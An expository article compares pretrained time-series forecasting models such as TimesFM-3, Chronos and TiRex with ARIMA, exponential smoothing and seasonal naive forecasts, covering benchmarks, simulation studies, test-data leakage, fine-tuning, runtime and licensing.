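The most useful recent comparison, run by the developers of PhaseFormer, a small nonlinear network, used a 720-step window for every model. Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce the results. TimeBase, a linear model with only 214 weights at horizon 96, scored 0.167 on Electricity against PatchTST's 0.169, and 0.404 against 0.420 on ETTh1 (lower is better). PatchTST was slightly ahead of TimeBase on Weather (0.223 against 0.227) and further ahead on Traffic (0.394 against 0.418), where PhaseFormer beat both with 0.386.

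The Traffic result is the best evidence in these benchmarks for a more complex model. Like the linear models, PatchTST forecasts each sensor from its own past, so its lead can't come from links between sensors. Sharing weights across the hours of the day doesn't explain the lead either, since it raises a linear map's error on Traffic by at most 2 percent. The remaining difference is nonlinearity, which PatchTST can learn from 862 series that behave alike.

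*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that small gains on these fixed datasets risk becoming the goal of the research. Much of the field now tests pretrained models on many new datasets, and Qiao and colleagues built their benchmark for that purpose.

Researchers in this dispute have also said little about classical forecasting. Nie and colleagues left out ARIMA because earlier papers had found it less effective than transformers. Ait Yahia and colleagues note that papers rarely report ARIMA or exponential smoothing on these benchmarks and almost never report the seasonal naive forecast. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues tested a state-space model with daily and weekly components, the natural Kalman filter for the hourly data.

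## Pretrained forecasting models against ARIMA and exponential smoothing

Researchers train PatchTST and DLinear separately on each dataset. Since 2024, Google, Amazon, Salesforce and others have released pretrained models, which users can apply to a new series without further training, so they are about as easy to use as automatic ARIMA or exponential smoothing. Whether they are also more accurate depends on the length of the series, its seasonal pattern, the horizon and the error measure.

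### How a pretrained model makes a forecast

A pretrained model has to accept series of very different sizes, such as a corner shop's sales and a country's economic output, so it first rescales its input, typically by subtracting the mean of the window and dividing by its standard deviation. Monthly sales of 200, 220 and 240 have a mean of 220 and a standard deviation of 16.3, so they become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The model reverses the rescaling on its forecast, so an output of 2 becomes 220 + 2 × 16.3, or about 253.

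The model then cuts the series into patches, as PatchTST does. In Google's latest model, which Jain and Sen (2026) describe in *TimesFM-3*, each patch covers 32 time steps, so eight years of monthly data become three tokens. Some of its attention layers look back along one series, and others look across several series at the same time step, which lets a promotion calendar influence a sales forecast. TimesFM-3 adds blank tokens for the whole horizon and fills them in one pass. Earlier versions produced patches one by one and fed each back in as input, so their errors accumulated.

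For every future step TimesFM-3 gives nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Developers commonly train such outputs with the quantile loss. For an outcome y and a forecast ŷ of quantile q, the loss is

2q (y − ŷ) if y is at or above ŷ

2(1 − q) (ŷ − y) if y is below ŷ

For a 90th-percentile forecast (q = 0.9), the quantile loss is 18 when the outcome is 10 units above the forecast and 2 when it is 10 units below. The average loss is lowest when outcomes exceed the forecast 10% of the time. At q = 0.5, the loss equals the absolute error, which the median minimizes. TimesFM-3 uses the median as its point forecast.

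Amazon's original Chronos rounds each scaled value to an entry in a fixed list and predicts the next entry, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its successor, Chronos-Bolt, uses patches and the quantile loss. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) show that large patches favour slow movements over fast ones and that training on a numerical error pulls forecasts toward the middle of the possible outcomes. If a series is equally likely to go to 0 or to 10, a forecast of 5 minimises the expected squared error, although 5 will never occur. The original Chronos can instead give each value half the probability. It forecast chaotic systems more accurately than Chronos-Bolt but did worse on many standard benchmarks.

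Salesforce's Moirai outputs a mixture of probability distributions, and the user samples from it to obtain quantiles. The table lists the models most relevant to the discussion below, mainly from the survey by Qiao and colleagues. TiRex is a recurrent network, and the others are transformers.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai | Salesforce | June 2024 | 91 million | Distribution |
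| Chronos-Bolt | Amazon | November 2024 | 205 million | Quantiles |
| TiRex | NX-AI | May 2025 | 35 million | Quantiles |
| Toto | Datadog | May 2025 | 151 million | Distribution |
| Moirai 2.0 | Salesforce | August 2025 | 11 million | Quantiles |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Google | September 2025 | 200 million | Quantiles |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | October 2025 | 120 million | Quantiles |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | August 2026 | 330 million | Quantiles |

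Google trained TimesFM-3 on more than a trillion data points. The documented sources are Wikipedia page views, Google search trends, artificial series and a collection that Salesforce assembled for pretraining. The model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can learn about a new series only from its input, like the transformers that Balim and colleagues tested on unknown linear systems.

### Standings on the public benchmarks

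Three large benchmarks rank these models. GIFT-Eval, from Salesforce, has 28 datasets with more than 144,000 series. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) defines 100 forecasting tasks, 46 of which include covariates such as prices or holidays. TIME, by Qiao and colleagues, has 98 tasks on 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used.

On fev-bench, a model's skill score compares it with the seasonal naive forecast. If rᵢ is the model's error on task i divided by the seasonal naive error, and there are R tasks, the score is

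1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_R)^(1/R)

A model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another scores 0. Shchur and colleagues also redraw the set of tasks at random 1,000 times to check whether one model still leads another when the tasks change.

When Google released TimesFM-3, it had the best average rank of any pretrained model on all three benchmarks. Researchers behind competing models created two of them, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, so those two were not designed to favor TimesFM-3. But an average rank does not measure the size of a lead, and Jain and Sen ranked TimesFM-3 only among pretrained models, so their results do not show how far ahead of ARIMA it is.

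The BOOM leaderboard compares pretrained models with statistical methods on data from the monitoring of computer systems. It reports each method's MASE divided by that of the naive forecast. Toto, the best pretrained model, scores 0.617, Chronos-Bolt 0.726, automatic ARIMA 0.824 and automatic exponential smoothing 0.842. Toto's error is therefore 25 percent lower than ARIMA's, although Datadog developed both Toto and the benchmark. The weakest pretrained model scores 0.991, worse than both classical methods.

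The comparison also depends on how well researchers run the classical methods. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) cites a review by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that papers often implement the statistical baselines badly, choose them selectively or leave them out. Classical methods won competitions as combinations, so a paper that tests only one makes the comparison easier for its own model.

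### Test data that the models may have seen

A pretrained model can also score well because its training data included the test series. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 models and found that only about 6 percent had never appeared in any of the models' training data. They also found that an overlap of 0.1 percent can change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

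A dataset counts as used if even one model trained on it, so the 6 percent figure does not mean that each model had seen 94 percent of its own tests. A dataset that one model trained on may still be a fair test of the others, but it can't show how that model ranks against them.

Removing the test series from the training data does not fully prevent leakage. Hyndman points out that a shock such as COVID affects many series at once, so a model trained on one country's figures for 2020 has indirect information about another's. Benchmarks with fresh data reduce this risk. On TIME, one such benchmark, newer versions of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai beat older ones, which suggests that the progress is not an effect of leakage. This protection is temporary, because developers can train their next models on any dataset that becomes public.

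### Nine known processes

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided leakage of individual series by generating their own. They simulated 200 series from each of nine random processes at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 7,200 series in 36 settings. The task was to forecast the next 12 values.

Five of the processes are ones that ARIMA or exponential smoothing can represent exactly. Three hover around a mean or drift, and two have a season of 12 steps. In a sixth, which ARIMA can represent apart from its noise, turbulent periods alternate with calm ones. No classical method in the study can represent the other three:

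- a level that jumps once, by ten times the standard deviation of the noise
- S-shaped growth that levels off
- demand that is zero in about 70 percent of periods

The comparison included TimesFM-3, automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, Theta, seasonal naive, and the average of the ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta forecasts. The classical methods were given information about which series had a 12-step season, while TimesFM-3 received only the series values.

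Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, methods, tests and five expectations in advance, on 8 September 2026. They kept this protocol in their own archive, not an outside registry, and according to the file times they finished it 22 minutes before the first forecast. None of the five expectations held without qualification. For example, they expected a classical method to win wherever it matched the process, most clearly on the shortest series, but TimesFM-3 usually had the lower error on those series.

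The next table shows each method's average MASE divided by the lowest average MASE in the same setting, so 1 is the best result. Ebrahim and colleagues chose this summary after seeing the forecasts.

| Method | Median of 36 settings | Worst setting | Worst, without two-cycle seasonal series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
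| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was rarely far from the best method and came first in 16 settings, compared with 10 for ARIMA. It clearly beat most of the other methods, but its advantage over ARIMA was statistically significant in only 11 settings, and ARIMA was significantly better in 9. In the remaining 16 settings, the difference was too small to detect with 200 series.

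This reliability was specific to TimesFM-3. Four other pretrained models had worst ratios about the same as ARIMA's or higher: 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. When Ebrahim and colleagues varied the processes' parameters at random and added outliers, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56.

On the series with a jump, TimesFM-3's forecast intervals were better calibrated than those of the classical methods. The jump raises the classical methods' estimate of the noise, which makes their intervals very wide. Their 80 percent intervals contained at least 97 percent of outcomes, while those of TimesFM-3 contained 83 to 89 percent and were about half as wide.

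### A correct model that cannot be estimated

ARIMA and exponential smoothing failed worst on seasonal series with 24 observations, which contain only two cycles. The table shows the average MASE on data from the seasonal ARIMA process, whose yearly pattern slowly changes.

| Observations | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.03 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
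| 48 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| 96 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.16 |

With four or more seasonal cycles, ARIMA was 21 to 24 percent more accurate than TimesFM-3, and even seasonal naive was more accurate than TimesFM-3. With two cycles, the ARIMA software fitted no seasonal models. For exponential smoothing, a seasonal model was selected for 8.5 percent of the seasonal ARIMA series and for none of the series generated by a seasonal exponential smoothing process. On the latter series, exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive, although it was the only method whose equations matched the data.

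The software's selection rule explains much of this. It picks the model with the lowest AICc, which adds a penalty of

2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

for k fitted parameters and n observations. The smallest seasonal smoothing model needs about 15 parameters, namely two smoothing constants, a starting level, eleven independent seasonal effects and the noise variance. Its penalty at n = 24 is 30 + 60 = 90, against 7 for simple smoothing with three parameters. To make up the difference, the seasonal model would have to cut the sum of squared errors about 30-fold. With 48 observations a cut to a little under half is enough. The rule guards against overfitting, and on two cycles it is so strict that it rejects the correct model. Seasonal naive avoids the problem because it takes the 12-step season as given and estimates nothing.

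An analyst with two years of monthly data could therefore use seasonal naive. At this length its error was 22 percent lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA process and about 1 percent lower on the seasonal exponential smoothing process. The headline comparison depends on this advantage. In another version, the classical methods had to test for a season before using one, which is impossible with two cycles. Seasonal naive then lost its advantage, and TimesFM-3 became the best method in the setting where ARIMA had done worst. ARIMA's worst ratio therefore fell to 1.58, close to TimesFM-3's 1.55, although its forecasts there had not improved.

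ARIMA also loses accuracy on short non-seasonal series because it has to select how many terms to include. When Ebrahim and colleagues set the number of terms to its true value and estimated only the coefficients, ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 ARIMA settings. At 24 observations, selecting the number of terms raised automatic ARIMA's error by 10 to 14 percent on the non-seasonal processes.

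TimesFM-3 did worse in seven of the eight seasonal settings when given the month of the year as a covariate.

The table's score of 2.41 for exponential smoothing at 96 observations is due to a fault in the Python package's parameter search. The R version of the same method scored 1.04.

### When forecasting zero wins

On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22 to 27 percent lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method. The error measure produces this gap, which looks like the model's clearest advantage.

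If a spare part sells nothing in seven weeks out of ten and five units in each of the other three, forecasting 0 every week gives a total absolute error of 15. Forecasting the average, 1.5, gives 7 × 1.5 + 3 × 3.5 = 21. The average does better on squared error, with a total of 52.5 against 75 for the zero forecast. MASE uses absolute errors, so forecasting zero scores better than forecasting the average when most values are zero. TimesFM-3's point forecast is its predicted median, which would be zero here if its predicted distribution matched the sales.

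Ebrahim and colleagues then added a forecast of zero for every period to the comparison. Its MASE (0.67 to 0.72) was lower than TimesFM-3's (0.68 to 0.78) at every length. On the squared-error measure used in the M5 competition, TimesFM-3 did worse than the mean of past demand. A manager who ordered stock by TimesFM-3's median forecast would have kept running out.

Part of the remedy is to average TimesFM-3's nine quantiles instead of taking the middle one, which gave a point forecast about as good as the mean of past demand. The model's quantiles were slightly less accurate than the quantiles of past sales. Demand in this process is independent from one period to the next, which is the most favourable case for using quantiles of past sales. Demand for real spare parts may have busy and quiet spells that a model could learn.

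### Longer horizons

Ebrahim and colleagues regenerated the series with 48 months to forecast. Over the first 24 months, TimesFM-3 still had a lower worst ratio than ARIMA. From month 25 to month 48, ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.41 and TimesFM-3's was 1.80, although TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median setting.

Those figures exclude the S-shaped growth process, where the pretrained models failed badly. In series of 200 observations, the values had levelled off near 200 when the forecast began. TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 by step 48, TimesFM-2.5 to 98, and Chronos-2 to 146. Repeating the last value gave a MASE of 1.11, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 8.37 for TimesFM-3. Nobody has established why the networks forecast a decline, and there are no equations to inspect. Plotting the forecast next to the history would have made the error obvious.

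### M4 series and new economic data

Simulated series are cleaner than real ones, so Ebrahim and colleagues also ran the test on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. Four entries from 2018 beat every pretrained model on these series. The table gives the OWA, the competition's combined error measure.

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| Montero-Manso and colleagues (2018 runner-up) | 0.831 |
| Smyl (2018 winner) | 0.848 |
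| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.900 |
| Naive 2 | 1.000 |

Ten methods were statistically indistinguishable when ranked on each series, including TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, TiRex and the average of three classical methods. That average is less than 1 percent behind TimesFM-3. The results may also overstate the pretrained models' accuracy, because M4 has been public for years. Amazon trained the first Chronos models on these monthly series, excluding the final 18 months used for testing.

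The series in this sample are long, with a median of 281 observations, so Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the forecasts using only the last 24, 48 or 96 values of each series. The table gives the MASE.

| Method | Last 24 | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
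| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With two years of data, the pretrained models had the lowest errors, and TimesFM-3's was 11 percent below ARIMA's. With four years, the classical average had caught up. As in the simulation, a network trained on many series was most useful when the series at hand was too short to fit a model. But seasonal naive, the best method on the simulated two-cycle series, was the worst here, because real series also have trends and less regular seasonal patterns.

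A third test compared forecasts with data from after the models' training ended. It used the 101 monthly American economic series in the FRED-MD database that were complete from 1990 to June 2026. All methods forecast the 18 months from January 2025 using the previous 20 years of data. ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the classical average at 0.556, while TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. Only seasonal naive was clearly worse than TimesFM-3 in the statistical tests. The medians of TimesFM-3 and ARIMA were close, at 0.426 and 0.411. A few series account for much of the gap in the means. For example, after the interest rate cuts of 2024, TimesFM-3 forecast that short-term rates would keep falling much further than they did.

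This is the real-data comparison with the least risk of test data leaking into training, because the test values did not exist when Google collected its documented training data. But it is small, and many of the series follow the same business cycle.

### How much data the classical methods need

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (July 2026) tried to find how much training data a classical method needs to overtake a pretrained one. On 30 public datasets, they compared six pretrained models (versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and the small model Lag-Llama) with seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and boosted trees. The classical methods learned from 2 to 100 percent of the training data, while the pretrained models used none.

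On 16 of the 30 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the classical methods at every amount of training data. On six, a classical method needed 5 percent of the data or less to take the lead. On the other eight, it needed at least 20 percent, and on two of those the pretrained models were ahead again at 100 percent.

The six early wins for classical methods came mostly on smooth series, in which each value is close to the last. On exchange rates, the naive forecast scored 1.615 and the best pretrained model 1.742. On the daily flow of the Saugeen River in Canada, exponential smoothing and Chronos-Bolt scored 1 percent apart. A pretrained model can hardly improve on simple methods for such series, because the last few values contain nearly all the available information.

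The pretrained models did best on electricity, traffic and pedestrian counts. On hourly pedestrian data, Chronos-Bolt scored 0.381 and the best classical method 1.291. The pretrained models' advantage is probably exaggerated. To save time, Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to at most 200 observations and allowed a season of at most 24 steps. Data recorded every 15 minutes have a daily cycle of 96 steps, and weekly flu figures have a yearly cycle of 52, so neither method could represent these cycles. They also used test error to pick the best of six pretrained models and the best of four classical ones, whereas a user has to choose a model before knowing its test error.

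The results for short datasets are also uncertain. Jerome and Simon averaged each large collection of short series into one series. For the quarterly data from the M3 competition, this left about nine test values, enough for only one eight-quarter forecast.

Fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on the new data, rarely helped. Jerome and Simon mainly used LoRA, a form that requires less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. It reduced the error by more than 5 percent on three datasets and increased it by more than 5 percent on eleven. On short series, the error rose by as much as 52 percent, a sign of overfitting.

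The researchers could not predict a dataset's group from its features. A random forest using length, seasonal strength, noise and autocorrelation was right 40 percent of the time, while always guessing that the pretrained model would win was right 53 percent of the time. They recommend starting with a pretrained model if there are fewer than 700 training observations and a noticeable season, and otherwise running a small test on one's own data.

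### Failures on simple patterns

A model can score well on average on real data and still forecast very simple patterns badly. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 28 kinds of artificial series, including straight lines, waves, exponential growth and pure noise. They gave Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto 208 values of each series and had them forecast the next 48.

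All three models underestimated exponential growth. Across the trend and periodic series, the true values changed about twice as much from step to step as the forecasts did. Taking logarithms turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, which Holt's method can extend.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that the usual rescaling of inputs does not make exponential growth impossible to represent, since fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series improved several measures by more than 50 percent. But fine-tuning on all 28 kinds of pattern at once brought little gain, and the model improved on some patterns at the expense of others. A conservative forecast may also reflect what the network learned from real data. Growth in sales or web traffic usually slows down, and Theta did well in the M3 competition with a trend only half as steep as the past one. However, a conservative forecast will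 be too low for a series that keeps compounding.

The models also made little use of helpful information in a second series. In one test, this series was an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so its last 48 values were the values to be forecast. On random walks, it lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value, though copying those 48 values would have lowered it to zero.

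The same weakness appeared in measurements from two gauges on the Delaware River, about 100 miles apart. Water takes roughly 14 hours to travel between them, so the upstream gauge gives advance notice of the flow downstream. Adding the upstream readings cut the MASE of DLinear, which has 840 parameters, from 8.82 to 6.69, but cut that of Chronos-2 only from 7.16 to 6.74. Chronos-2 used little of the new information, though unlike DLinear it had not been trained on this river. Ghoroghchian and colleagues did not test TimesFM-3, which Google trained on several series at once.

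### Speed and licences

Pretrained models are not always the expensive option. Ebrahim and colleagues timed the methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations.

| Method | Hardware | Time per series |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | One processor core | 2.8 ms |
| Theta | One processor core | 9.1 ms |
| TimesFM-3 | Consumer graphics card | 24.9 ms |
| TimesFM-3 | Processor, 12 threads | 47.1 ms |
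| Automatic exponential smoothing | One processor core | 107 ms |
| Automatic ARIMA | One processor core | 2,370 ms |

For 30,000 such series, ARIMA would need about 20 hours on one core and TimesFM-3 about 12 minutes on the graphics card. ARIMA is slow because it tries many models for each series, but the work divides easily among cores. On the main simulation, the four classical methods together took 7.3 minutes on 22 cores, compared with 3.2 minutes for TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 also takes up about 1.3 gigabytes of memory, while a fitted classical model is a handful of numbers. Other drawbacks Hyndman mentions are having to host a model, depending on its supplier and being unable to explain its forecasts.

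Google licenses TimesFM-3's published weights only for non-commercial use, so a shop would need a separate agreement to plan its orders with them. In August 2026, Jain and Sen said the model would come to Google's BigQuery database service within weeks. TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 have the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but all were less reliable than TimesFM-3 in the simulation.
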